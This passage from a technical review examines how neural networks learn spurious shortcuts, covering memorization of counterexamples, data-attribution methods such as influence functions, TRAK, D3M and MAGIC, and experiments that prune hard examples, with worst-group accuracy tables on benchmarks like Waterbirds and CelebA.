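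The theorem also assumes that $d$ is much larger than $\log n$, which seems too weak. This condition makes the private details of any two examples nearly perpendicular, but a linear model can't memorize a tenth of $n$ examples with far fewer than $n$ coordinates. The result is safer to apply when there are more coordinates than examples.

A small calculation shows how the outcome depends on the private details. Take the simulation's proportions, 900 aligned and 100 conflicting examples, and leave out all noise in the core feature and the shortcut. Let $c$ be the core feature's contribution to the score for the correct label and $g$ the shortcut's, so that the score before memorization is $c + g$ on an aligned example and $c - g$ on a conflicting one. Private details of squared size $e^2$ supply whatever is missing from a score of 1. The smallest weights that fit every training label exactly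 then minimize

$$c^2 + \frac{g^2}{25} + \frac{900\,(1-c-g)^2 + 100\,(1-c+g)^2}{e^2}$$

| $e^2$ | Core contribution $c$ | Shortcut contribution $g$ | Score on a new aligned example | Score on a new conflicting example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 500 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| 5,000 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.70 | −0.52 |
| 50,000 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.28 | −0.25 |

All four models fit the training data perfectly, but only the first classifies new conflicting examples correctly. The 100 counterexamples share the core feature, so their combined pull on it is $100 \times 1^2 = 100$. This outweighs the private details of any one counterexample when $e^2$ is 50, but not when it is 500. The result depends on the number of examples relative to $e^2$, so collecting ten times as many photographs in the same proportions would move a model up one row. Counterexamples are therefore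 "few" relative to how much private detail each one has, and 5% of a large dataset may be enough even when 5% of a small one isn't.

Some direct evidence suggests that real networks treat exceptions this way. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports a small set of neurons that strongly affect a network's training accuracy on conflicting examples but hardly affect its accuracy on aligned ones. Bayat and colleagues estimated self-influence on Waterbirds and found higher values for the conflicting groups.

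A network can also keep relying on a shortcut without memorizing anything. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, every training step uses fresh examples, so memorization is impossible, yet the network still relies on the shortcut. Longer training may fix this kind of failure, whereas a network that has memorized its counterexamples has almost no training error left to learn from.

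### Training against held-out predictions

Bayat and colleagues' remedy, memorization-aware training (MAT), relies on a network being unable to memorize examples it wasn't trained on. They train two networks on random halves of the data, using an earlier method called XRM that encourages both to rely on shortcuts. Each network then predicts the labels of the other's half. These held-out predictions mostly follow the shortcut, so they tend to be wrong on examples that conflict with it. The final network trains on all the data, with the logarithm of each held-out probability added to its own score for that label.

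Suppose the held-out networks follow the background, and calibration assigns a 90% probability to the label that the background suggests. Before the final network has learned anything, its residual is then 0.1 on an aligned example and 0.9 on a conflicting one. With nine aligned examples for every conflicting one, the two groups' effects on the shortcut are equal and opposite, so they cancel. Their effects on the core feature point the same way, so the network learns the core feature.

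Worst-group accuracy improved on all four benchmarks. The first two results columns are for models chosen using group labels in the validation data, and the last three are for models chosen without group labels. The XRM column is for a method that instead uses the same held-out mistakes to divide the examples into groups, then trains a model to minimize the loss on the worst group.

| Benchmark | Ordinary | MAT | Ordinary, no group labels | MAT, no group labels | XRM, no group labels |
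|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 88.1% | 66.4% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 90.5% | 54.3% | 89.9% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 74.6% | 67.9% | 73.0% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 69.5% | 74.0% | 67.2% | 68.1% | 72.2% |

The gain came with lower average accuracy on some benchmarks. On Waterbirds, with validation labels, it fell from 97.3% to 90.4%. The last two columns are close except on CivilComments, where MAT is about four points worse, so most of the benefit seems to come from knowing which examples the held-out networks got wrong, and less from how MAT uses that knowledge. The results are good evidence that ordinary training leaves information in the conflicting examples unused, but weaker evidence that memorization is the reason, because giving those examples more influence could also help a network that is merely slow to learn the core feature.

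### When does memorization win?

In the linear calculation, weight decay makes the problem worse, even though it discourages the large weights that memorization needs. A ridge penalty $L$ has the same effect on $c$ and $g$ as adding $L$ to $e^2$, so it moves the model down the table. The penalty affects weak features most, and here the core feature is weaker than the shortcut.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* generalizes this result. In linear regression with more examples than coordinates and no penalty, reliance on the shortcut is zero on average. As the penalty increases, reliance first rises. It later falls because a very large penalty shrinks all predictions. The shortcut column in the table also rises and then falls, but in the last row the model still gets new conflicting examples wrong, even though the shortcut contributes less. The paper also proves that, under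 certain conditions, the penalty with the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in the range where reliance is still rising. Tuning weight decay on data that resemble the training set may therefore select a model that relies on the shortcut.

The paper links this to model size as well. A very wide model with random features and no penalty makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a penalty of

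$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2\tilde\mu^2 d}{\mu_1^2\, n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $d$ is half the number of input coordinates, and $\mu_1$ and $\tilde\mu$ measure the linear and non-linear parts of the model's activation function. The width doesn't appear in the formula. Once a model is wide enough, making it wider hardly changes its reliance on the shortcut, while doubling the data halves the hidden penalty.

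Regularization looks more effective in experiments with deep networks. *Elastic Representation* (2025) added penalties on a network's internal representation. Strengthening them raised accuracy on the two minority groups in CelebA until it exceeded average accuracy. The method also did better on the worst group than plain weight decay. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) tested methods that train a network to ignore marked parts of an image. On DecoyDERM, a dataset with a planted shortcut, the accuracy of the methods that used weight decay depended on its strength and hardly at all on how many images were marked.

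These results don't contradict the linear theory outright, because the theory assumes fixed features and a deep network's features change with the penalty. The effect of weight decay also depends on upweighting. Sagawa and colleagues found that stronger weight decay improved performance on the worst group in their large upweighted models. A penalty that stops a model from memorising individual counterexamples leaves some error on them, and upweighting can then give that error more influence on training. Weight decay is therefore most likely to help when something else in the training already favours the conflicting examples.

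A large learning rate may favour counterexamples without any group labels, through the confident early mistakes that Barsbey and colleagues described. They trained most of their networks until they fitted all the training data, whatever the learning rate, so the difference in robustness must come from how the networks fitted the counterexamples rather than how well. Across datasets, accuracy on balanced test data correlated strongly with the peak share of a batch's loss that came from counterexamples during training. In their comparisons, a large learning rate did at least as well as weight decay, batch size and several other settings, and combining it with weight decay sometimes worked better still.

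In one artificial task, a strong spurious correlation even made networks more likely to learn the true rule. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained tiny transformers (the type of network behind language models) to tell whether the sum of five integers is odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest integer is odd or even. They counted a run as a success if it ever reached 100% accuracy on test sequences where the shortcut was always wrong.

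| Share of aligned training examples | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% of runs | 0% of runs |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang suggest that when most examples are aligned, the network soon fits them and their gradients vanish, so the counterexamples dominate the rest of training. But in the one-layer networks with 90% of examples aligned, the counterexamples' gradient was also about nine times as large as that of the aligned examples, and no run succeeded. A large gradient from the counterexamples is therefore not enough if the network can't easily learn the right rule from it. The task itself may explain part of the correlation's benefit. With balanced data, no single integer gives any information about whether the sum is odd, so training has little to start from, and even a misleading correlation may help it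 get started. Even at 10% of this training set, there are also more than 1,600 counterexamples.

Stronger weight decay made the success less stable. At 90%, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head networks still reached perfect accuracy at some point, but 15 of those later came close to relying on the shortcut again.

### How this fits with the effect of hard examples

Both accounts start from the residual, and both predict that a network will rely more on a shortcut when its core features are hard to learn. The comparison of strategies on 1,000 photographs connects them. If the animal is unrecognisable in 220 of the photographs, the shortcut is the easier strategy, but deleting 30 of those 220 makes the core feature easier. A hard aligned example thus both pushes the network towards the shortcut and makes the core feature harder to use instead. Nagarajan and colleagues similarly suspect that hard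 examples make the norm grow.

The accounts apply to different data. Memorized exceptions can't explain the line on the CIFAR-10 images, because no training image there contradicted it. The table for Bayat and colleagues' model has no hard examples. Every animal is equally clear, and the network still learns the wrong rule because most examples are aligned. In that model, it doesn't matter which aligned examples an experimenter deletes, and removing 10 of 900 would change almost nothing. But if hard examples cause most of the reliance on the shortcut, removing 10 of them should have a much larger effect than removing 10 examples at random.

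The two explanations also differ on which counterexamples are worth collecting. If only the residual matters, the best image of a cow on sand would be one the network finds very hard to recognise, since it would counteract the shortcut for longest. If memorization is the obstacle, an easily recognisable one is better, because the network can fit it through features it shares with other cows.

A network's ability to memorize has opposite effects on rare and common shortcuts. When only a few hard examples contain a shortcut, a network that memorizes them can fit them without learning the shortcut. When nearly all examples contain it, memorizing the few exceptions lets the network keep relying on the shortcut. This might reconcile Sagawa and colleagues' results with Yang and colleagues' observation that VGG16 learned rare shortcuts slightly less than the much smaller ResNet20. Yang and colleagues'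 training sets contained no exceptions, so extra capacity could only help the network fit the shortcut examples without using the shortcut. But the two networks also differ in design, so comparing them gives only weak evidence for an effect of size, and nobody seems to have tested both rare and common shortcuts while varying the size of a single architecture.

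## Can the responsible examples be found?

Yang et al. and Mulchandani and Kim planted the shortcut themselves, so they knew which training examples carried it. In an ordinary dataset, nobody knows in advance which photographs led the network to rely on a shortcut. The most direct way to find out would be to leave out one photograph at a time, retrain the network and measure what changes. For Waterbirds, that would take 4,795 training runs, or several times as many to average out the effects of the random seed. Researchers therefore usually estimate each example's influence from networks they have already trained, a practice known as data attribution.

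### Influence functions

The classic estimate, the influence function, comes from statistics in the 1970s. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, review its use in deep learning. Suppose that training on $n$ examples has produced weights $\theta$. Leaving out the training example $z$ changes the loss on a test example $t$ by approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(t)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z)$$

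The gradient on the right, $\nabla_\theta \ell(z)$, measures how $z$ pushes on the weights. At the end of training, the pushes from all the examples cancel out. Leaving out $z$ shifts the weights until the remaining pushes cancel again.

How far the weights move depends on the Hessian $H$, which measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. In a sharply curved direction, a small movement restores the balance, but in a nearly flat one the weights must move far. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian turns the missing push into this movement, and the gradient on the left turns the movement into a change in the loss on $t$. A positive result means that $z$ helps the network with $t$, and a negative result means that the network would do better on $t$ without $z$.

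In the earlier linear regression, the curvature for the shortcut's weight is proportional to the denominator $ks^2 + nv + L$, so a single carrier can have a large influence when that denominator is small.

The formula is hard to apply to a deep network. ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian has more than 100 trillion entries. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Training usually stops earlier, when the Hessian may still have negative curvature in some directions. Researchers usually substitute a related matrix that never has negative curvature and add a constant to its diagonal. The influence scores then depend partly on that constant.

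### Datamodels and TRAK

A linear datamodel predicts the network's output directly from the list of examples in its training set $D$. If $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of $z$, the datamodel approximates the score $f(z) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ as a sum:

$$f(z) \approx \sum_{i \in D} \tau_i(z)$$

The coefficient $\tau_i(z)$ is the estimated contribution of training example $i$. One way to find the coefficients is to train many networks on random subsets of the data and fit a linear regression to their outputs, but this takes a lot of computing. TRAK, a method from 2023, estimates them from gradients instead:

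1. Train a network and compute the gradient of $f$ with respect to the weights for every training and test example.
2. Multiply each gradient by the same random matrix, which shrinks millions of numbers to a much shorter list $g$. Such random projections roughly preserve the dot products between gradients, which the next step needs.
3. Treat the network as a linear model with these short lists as its inputs, and compute

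$$\tau_i(z) = g(z)^\top \Bigl(\sum_j g(z_j)\,g(z_j)^\top\Bigr)^{-1} g(z_i)\,(1 - p_i)$$

4. Repeat with other networks and average the results.

The matrix in brackets replaces the Hessian, and $1-p_i$ is the residual on training example $i$. A training example therefore gets a large coefficient if its gradient resembles the test example's and the network still fits that training example poorly. This is the same combination of similarity and residual as in Bombari and Mondelli's formula for memorized backgrounds.

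Suppose that a network often mistakes camels on grass for cows, and that TRAK gives these coefficients for three such camels in a validation set:

| Training photograph | Camel 1 | Camel 2 | Camel 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cow on grass | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.90 |
| Clear cow on grass | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Camel on grass | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Camel on sand | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

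(The numbers are invented.) Leaving out the hard cow should raise the three scores by 0.90 in total, or 0.30 on average. If the network's score for "camel" is −0.2 on a typical camel on grass, an increase of 0.30 is enough to correct the answer. Leaving out the clear cow would make almost no difference.

### Removing the examples that hurt the worst group

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, turned this calculation into a method for choosing which examples to remove. They average the coefficients of each training example $i$ over every validation group $g$, which gives $\tau_i(g)$. They then combine the groups into a group alignment score:

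$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau_i(g)}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}$$

Here $\ell_g$ is the network's average loss on group $g$, so groups with high loss count most. D3M removes every training example with a negative score and trains a new network on the rest. It needs group labels for the validation set but not for the much larger training set.

Suppose the example has only two groups, with a loss of 2.0 for camels on grass and 0.1 for cows on grass. The groups then have weights of 0.87 and 0.13. If the hard cow contributes 0.40 to the score of an average cow on grass, its alignment score is $0.87 \times (-0.30) + 0.13 \times 0.40 = -0.21$, and D3M removes it. If the clear cow contributes 0.20, its alignment score is about 0.01, and D3M keeps it.

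A second version, Auto-D3M, works without group labels. It assumes that the network relies on different training examples for a failing group than for the rest of its class. For each class, it collects the coefficients of all validation examples and finds the direction in which they vary most. It splits the class along that direction so that the worse-performing part contains 35% of the examples, and treats the two parts as groups.

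Jain and colleagues tested both versions on Waterbirds, MultiNLI and two tasks made from CelebA. CelebA-Blond is the usual hair-colour task. In CelebA-Age the label is "young" or "old", and gender is again the shortcut. The last column gives the results when they deleted random examples until all the groups were the same size.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | D3M | Auto-D3M | Equal-sized groups |
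|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-Age | 56.7% | 75.6% | 76.0% | 68.5% |
| CelebA-Blond | 45.9% | 90.0% | 83.8% | 88.3% |
| Waterbirds | 57.9% | 87.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| MultiNLI | 67.2% | 76.0% | 75.0% | 67.8% |

These are worst-group accuracies, and the improvements are large. On CelebA-Age, D3M also raised the average accuracy over all four groups, from 77.96% to 81.05%. The MultiNLI result for Auto-D3M is not fully automatic, because Jain and colleagues looked through the candidate directions and picked the one that separated sentences with negation from those without.

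They also used Auto-D3M to look for unknown shortcuts in ImageNet. For example, it separated tench (a kind of fish) photographed with people from tench without people. For red wolves, worst-group accuracy rose from 22.6% to 39.3% with Auto-D3M and to 52.4% when a person labeled the groups. Overall ImageNet accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points. Each class has only 50 test images, so the group figures are rough. The published version of the paper, *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, covers seven ImageNet classes and includes error bars.

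### How concentrated is the influence?

Jain and colleagues conclude that a small number of examples often drive worst-group error disproportionately. The only benchmark for which they give a count is CelebA-Age, where D3M removed about 10,000 of 50,000 photographs. That is 20% of the data, compared with the 0.2% that carried the line in Mulchandani and Kim's CIFAR-10 experiment. Making the groups equal in size removes 30,000, or three times as many, although the paper's introduction says 2.4 times. (A ratio of 2.4 would mean 12,500 removals. That may be the number of photographs with negative scores, since the paper says this rule removes slightly more than the best number.)

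For the other benchmarks, we know only how much balancing would remove, which is about 95% of Waterbirds, 97% of CelebA-Blond and 96% of MultiNLI, based on the sizes of their smallest groups. D3M could therefore remove far fewer examples than balancing and still remove most of the data.

The number removed is also a poor measure of concentration, because the rule removes photographs with slightly negative scores as well as those with very negative ones. Jain and colleagues therefore removed photographs from CelebA-Age in order, from the most negative score up. The best number to remove was only slightly below the number with negative scores. The harm must come from thousands of photographs, although the first few hundred may account for much more of it than the last few hundred.

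The choice of photographs to remove mattered, so influence is still uneven. The training set has 40,000 aligned photographs and 10,000 conflicting ones. If all the removed photographs were aligned, three aligned photographs remained for every conflicting one, yet the network did better than with equal-sized groups. Part of that advantage comes from having more data. When Jain and colleagues sampled the groups equally often without shrinking the dataset, worst-group accuracy was also 75.6%. In the published version, they ran a better control, removing the same number of aligned photographs at random. D3M improved accuracy with fewer removals.

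### What the removed photographs had in common

CelebA has many annotations besides age and gender, so Jain and colleagues could average the scores over photographs that shared an age label and one other attribute. The five subsets with the most negative averages were young people with gray hair, young people with blond hair, and old people with five-o'clock shadow, bushy eyebrows or sideburns. After they removed all photographs in these subsets, worst-group accuracy rose to 68.4%. This increase was about 60% of D3M's, and a person can describe each subset in a few words.

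A gray-haired person labeled "young" is a plausible example of a hard core feature, since gray hair suggests the opposite label. But Jain and colleagues also found many labeling errors in these subsets, which raises the same objection as with the hardest CIFAR-10 images. The error they describe, platinum blond hair annotated as gray, could not have affected the network's training, because the network trained on age labels, not hair annotations. It is unclear how many of the age labels were wrong.

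The alignment score measures harm to the worst group from any cause, not only from reliance on gender. A photograph of a gray-haired woman labeled "young" weakens the link between gray hair and age, which makes old women harder to recognise as old whether or not the network uses gender. To separate these effects, an experimenter could correct the age labels of the removed photographs, put them back and retrain. If worst-group accuracy stays near 75%, the wrong labels caused most of the harm.

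Conflicting examples are easier to find than the aligned ones that taught the shortcut. After training a network, Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, slightly alters each training image and checks whether the network's answer changes. The answer changes far more often on conflicting examples, which fits the idea that networks memorize them through fragile details. Using these detections to rebalance the training set raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. However, the test cannot identify which photographs of waterbirds on water did the most to teach the network to rely on the background.

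### Do influential examples carry the shortcut?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested influence functions on a shortcut they had planted. They pasted birds onto pictures of sky and dogs onto pictures of a bamboo forest, then trained a small network on 8,600 of these images. The network learned the shortcut, since it classified empty backgrounds as the matching animal 97% of the time. For each of 50 inputs, they looked at the 86 most influential training images (the top 1%). On average, 91% of these carried the shortcut.

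The 91% figure is hard to judge because the paper doesn't make clear how often a random image would count as spurious. If every training image had a planted background, as the main text describes, the figure should be 100% for any selection. If "spurious" means having the same background as the input, a random selection would score about 50%. Even then, the result would show only that influential examples tend to carry the shortcut, not that the other images with the same background have little influence. Adebayo and colleagues call for much more testing.

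In *Influence Tuning*, Han and Tsvetkov (2021) used influence to change what a network learns. They trained BERT to tell short sentences from long ones. Each training sentence began with "Negative." or "Positive.", and this prefix matched the sentence's length 90% of the time. If BERT used only length, long training sentences should have about the same influence on another long sentence whichever prefix they have. Han and Tsvetkov measured influence as the cosine similarity between gradients, which ranges from −1 to 1. After ordinary training, the average influence was 0.093 higher when the two sentences had the same prefix than when they had different ones. The difference was only 0.019 when they trained BERT without any prefixes.

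Influence tuning adds the square of this difference to the training loss, in steps that alternate with ordinary training. It reduced the difference to 0.035 and raised accuracy on a test set with random prefixes from 76.0% to 80.5%. Training without prefixes gave 85.0%. In a second task, the label depended on the form of the main verb, and the shortcut depended on which article came first. Influence tuning raised accuracy on this task from 75.3% to 88.2%.

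The method requires each example to be labeled with its shortcut, though labeling 5% of the examples was enough for a smaller gain. (Some runs with fewer labels failed to fit even the training data, and Han and Tsvetkov left those out of the averages.) The gains are good evidence that influence scores contain information about shortcuts. But the method compares whole groups of sentences, so it can't show whether a few sentences in a group matter more than the rest. A simpler version, which makes BERT's internal representations of the two groups more alike, worked even better on the first task. The gains therefore don't depend on influence scores accurately predicting what would happen if a sentence were missing.

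### Single influences don't simply add up

D3M predicts the effect of removing thousands of examples by adding up each example's estimated influence. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested such sums on logistic regression. For each of five datasets, they chose 1,700 groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data and retrained the model without each group. Many of the groups consisted of similar examples. The sums ranked the groups almost correctly, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but usually underestimated the effects. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which the sum and a more accurate approximation had opposite signs. They left open whether the rankings would be as accurate for neural networks.

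These sums are particularly inaccurate for examples that share a shortcut. In the earlier regression with ten carriers of size 1 and $nv + L = 6$, the shortcut's weight is $10r/16 = 0.63r$, and deleting all ten carriers would bring it to about zero. At this weight, each carrier has a residual of $0.375r$. The influence function divides each carrier's push by the curvature of 16, so the summed estimate is $10 \times 0.375r/16 = 0.23r$, little more than a third of the true effect.

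Each estimate is for removing one carrier while the other nine stay in the training set, where they would keep most of the shortcut in place. With a pattern of size 15, the carriers' remaining residual is 0.3% of $r$, and the sum of the estimates captures only 0.3% of the effect. In this model, each carrier's estimated effect shrinks as the shortcut is learned more completely from the carriers.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found that the underestimates are worst when a model has at least as many parameters as training examples. They divide each estimate by $1 - h_i$, where $h_i$ is the share of the curvature that comes from example $i$. This made the sums much more accurate for logistic regression on image, text and audio features when they removed up to 5% of the examples. For the ten carriers, $h_i$ is $1/16$, so the correction raises the sum only from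 $0.23r$ to $0.25r$. Their theorem assumes that different examples affect the model in nearly unrelated directions, which isn't true of examples that share a strong shortcut.

### Hard examples can top every list

In deep networks, estimates from influence functions can also differ from the results of actual retraining. Zhu and Cangelosi describe work by Basu and colleagues and by Bae and colleagues that found such discrepancies. The causes include random starting weights, the path training takes and a loss with more than one minimum.

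Han and Tsvetkov also note, as earlier researchers had, that a few training examples with very large gradients can appear among the most influential for many unrelated test examples. Hard examples usually have large gradients, so they may fill the list of influential examples for any test example. To tell whether they matter for the shortcut in particular, an experimenter could compare the list for camels on grass with the list for camels on sand.

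Han and Tsvetkov avoid the problem by using cosine similarity, which ignores the length of each gradient. But the length partly reflects how much an example really influences the network. In the earlier calculation, a carrier that the network couldn't classify pushed 28 times as hard on the shortcut as an easy one. If their gradients pointed in the same direction, cosine similarity would rate the two as equally influential.

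### How accurate are the estimates now?

Attribution has become much more accurate for small changes to the training set. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fixed the starting weights and the order of the data, so the same training set always produced the same network. They then computed the exact influence function by working backwards through every step of training. To test this method, they repeatedly removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10, retrained the network and compared the predicted and actual losses. The rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods, including TRAK. Part of this gap may arise because TRAK is designed to predict the average behaviour of many networks rather than the behaviour of one.

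*Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source attribution library, reports similar accuracy for MAGIC on a small language model, based on 400 retrained models. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) examines why methods that follow the course of training go wrong. One reason is that their formulas may not match the optimizer, batches or learning rates used in the real run.

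MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the network, and this has to be repeated for every test example. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to recover the scores for many test examples at once. For a shortcut, one calculation might be enough, because MAGIC can also work with a single number such as the average loss on all camels on grass.

However, Ilyas and Engstrom tested only random removals, and MAGIC's predictions became less accurate when they removed 20% of the data. D3M removed about 20% of CelebA-Age, selecting photographs that harmed the same groups. We therefore can't infer from the high correlations how well MAGIC would predict the effects of that kind of removal.

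A MAGIC score also describes only one training run. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) warns that a ranking of blocks of training data may not hold for another random seed. This matters for rare shortcuts, because in Hartley and Tsaftaris's experiments the effect of a single marked image could change sign from one seed to the next. Averaging over many seeds would help, and Jain and colleagues averaged their TRAK scores over 100 networks.

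Larger parts of training may be easier to score than single examples. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) divides training into stages and estimates how much each one contributed to a shortcut in CelebA and CivilComments. In separate three-stage experiments, its estimates correlated strongly with the results of retraining. But a stage contains thousands of examples, so the method can't identify the few that might be responsible.

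### Why retraining is stronger evidence

Even if the ranking is perfectly accurate, removing the top examples may not remove the shortcut, because the network may still learn it from the remaining examples, like the 990 ordinary cows in the toy calculation. Retraining without the top examples directly tests whether the shortcut remains.

*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution in language models, includes a test of this kind. It plants false facts in the training data, removes the ten highest-ranked examples for each fact's subject, retrains the model, and measures how often the false fact persists, averaged over five runs.

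D3M's worst-group accuracies were measured on retrained networks, so they hold even if TRAK's scores are inaccurate. A rough ranking can still pick out a useful set of examples to remove. But the 75.6% worst-group accuracy on CelebA-Age came from removing about 10,000 photographs together, which doesn't show that each one did harm. A quite different selection might have worked just as well.

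## Does removing a few examples remove the shortcut?

Jain and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on one CelebA task by removing about a fifth of the training photographs, far more than a few. Mulchandani and Kim removed a much smaller share and compared removing hard examples with removing easy ones from the same group.

### Men with eyeglasses

Mulchandani and Kim fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 to tell men from women in CelebA photographs. Women with eyeglasses appeared only in the test set, and accuracy on them measured how much the network relied on the glasses. This accuracy was high when the training set contained no glasses, and it fell significantly when the training set included a few men with glasses.

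Mulchandani and Kim then ranked the photographs of men with glasses by difficulty, removed some and trained again. When they removed the hardest 10%, accuracy on women with glasses rose significantly and overall accuracy hardly changed. When they removed the easiest instead, accuracy on women with glasses didn't improve, even with 97% of the men with glasses gone. Removing the same number of hard or easy photographs changes the group sizes equally, so the difference must come from which photographs they removed.

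The two percentages can be used to estimate roughly how uneven the photographs' effects are. Suppose, as in the earlier toy calculation with cows, that each photograph adds a fixed amount of push and the network relies on glasses once the total passes a threshold. The hardest 3% then pass the threshold on their own, but the easiest 90% do not, although there are thirty times as many of them. On average, one of the hardest photographs must therefore add more than thirty times as much push as one of the easier ones. Real accuracy changes gradually, so this figure is only a guide, but it is close to the earlier ratio of 28 between the push of an undecided carrier and that of an easy one.

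The experiment removed only a small number of photographs, but it isn't clear exactly how many. In the paper's main text, 10% of the men wear glasses and the removed photographs make up 1% of the training set. The appendix lists 2,500 men with glasses, 2,500 men without and 5,000 women. With those counts, a tenth of the men with glasses is 250 photographs, or 2.5% of the set. If only 10% of the 5,000 men wore glasses, a tenth of them would be 50 photographs, which is 1% of the men but 0.5% of the set.

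Wrong labels could explain part of the result, as with the hardest CIFAR-10 images. A photograph of a woman with glasses that CelebA labels "male" would probably rank among the hardest, but the benefit of removing it is not evidence about the effect of removing photographs of men who are hard to recognise.

### Pruning without knowing the shortcut, and with group labels

To remove the hardest men with glasses, an experimenter has to know who wears glasses. Mulchandani and Kim studied when this knowledge is unnecessary by looking at where examples with a shortcut fall in a difficulty ranking of the whole training set. In their runs with the line on randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, almost all the images with a strong line were in the easier half of the ranking, because the line made them easy to classify. Images with a weak line were spread evenly over the ranking, as were the men with glasses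 in CelebA. In MultiNLI, the easiest quarter of the data contained almost half of the examples with negation words, and the hardest quarter contained 15%.

If the shortcut is weak and spread evenly, Mulchandani and Kim recommend pruning the same share of the hardest examples from every class. The hardest tenth of a class should then include roughly the hardest tenth of its examples with the shortcut, whatever the shortcut is. Pruning this way also removes many hard examples without the shortcut, but it improved accuracy on women with glasses without any tuning of settings.

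Mulchandani and Kim also tested pruning on Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet categories in which the objects usually appear with strong cues in the surroundings. Photographs of skis and of dog sleds both tend to show snow, trees, hills and people. They kept 100 random ski photographs and only 59 dog sled photographs, chosen to show as little of this scenery as possible. The trained network misclassified some dog sleds as skis but no skis as dog sleds. Pruning a small share of the hardest photographs in each class reduced these errors. This shortcut is more natural than a line or a word, and it involves several cues at once. But a tenth of the ski class is only ten photographs, and the network had been pretrained on ImageNet, so its pretraining data probably included both categories.

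If the shortcut is strong, the hardest examples in a class are mostly those without it. In that case, Mulchandani and Kim use group labels to find the examples that contain the shortcut and prune the hardest of those. The table shows the results they report for this method and others.

| Method | What it does | Waterbirds, worst group | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Minimizes average loss | 74.81% | 65.9% |
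| JTT | Trains twice, giving more weight to examples the first network got wrong | 86.7% | 72.6% |
| Group DRO | Minimizes the loss on the worst group | 86.0% | 77.7% |
| DFR | Retrains only the last layer, on balanced groups | 90.2% | 71.5% |
| PDE | Starts with a small balanced set and adds examples | 90.3% | not given |
| Pruning hard carriers | Removes the hardest examples with the shortcut | 90.93% | 75.88% |

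The pruning results are weaker than the paper's claim of state of the art suggests. Group DRO does better on MultiNLI, and pruning's lead over DFR and PDE on Waterbirds is about the size of the variation between runs. Pruning also lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.10% to 92.48%, while DFR kept it at 97.0%.

The Waterbirds result is also weak evidence about removing a few examples, because Mulchandani and Kim made the two classes equal in size as part of the pruning. The training set has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, so equalizing the classes means removing at least 2,569 landbirds, more than half of the whole set. If all of these come from land backgrounds, the share of landbirds shown on water rises from 5% to 17%. Much of the improvement may come from this change in proportions.

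MultiNLI is better evidence because its classes are already similar in size. Mulchandani and Kim again compared hard and easy examples from the same group. Removing hard examples with negation words raised worst-group accuracy, but removing easy ones did not. Jain and colleagues reached only 67.8% on MultiNLI by making all groups the same size, so more balanced groups alone are unlikely to explain Mulchandani and Kim's 75.88%.

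### Ten datasets where hard examples mostly help

Dharmasiri and colleagues give people who don't know what shortcuts their data contain nearly the opposite advice, which is to keep the hardest examples, provided that the subset is large enough. They trained networks on subsets of ten datasets with known shortcuts. To choose the subsets they used five scores:

- EL2N
- how often the network forgets an example during training
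- how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes
- the example's distance from the nearest cluster centre in a pretrained network's internal representation
- its distance from the centre of its own class in that representation

They kept the classes as equal in size as the data allowed, and trained for the same number of steps on every subset. These are the worst-group accuracies when they kept 40% of the data, using EL2N to rank the examples:

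| Dataset | Task and shortcut | Random 40% | Hardest 40% | Easiest 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | Digit; colour | 62.0% | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Waterbirds | Bird; background | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog; indoors or outdoors | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% |
| UrbanCars-A | City or country car; background and nearby object | 16.8% | 23.2% | 7.2% |
| UrbanCars-B | Same; background | 44.8% | 52.0% | 15.6% |
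| UrbanCars-C | Same; nearby object | 52.0% | 54.0% | 49.6%* |
| NICO++ | Object; context | 44.0% | 44.0% | 32.0% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment; mention of a social group | 77.4% | 63.0% | 43.2%* |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction; negation word | 60.5% | 46.0%* | 46.0% |
| CelebA | Hair colour; gender | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% |

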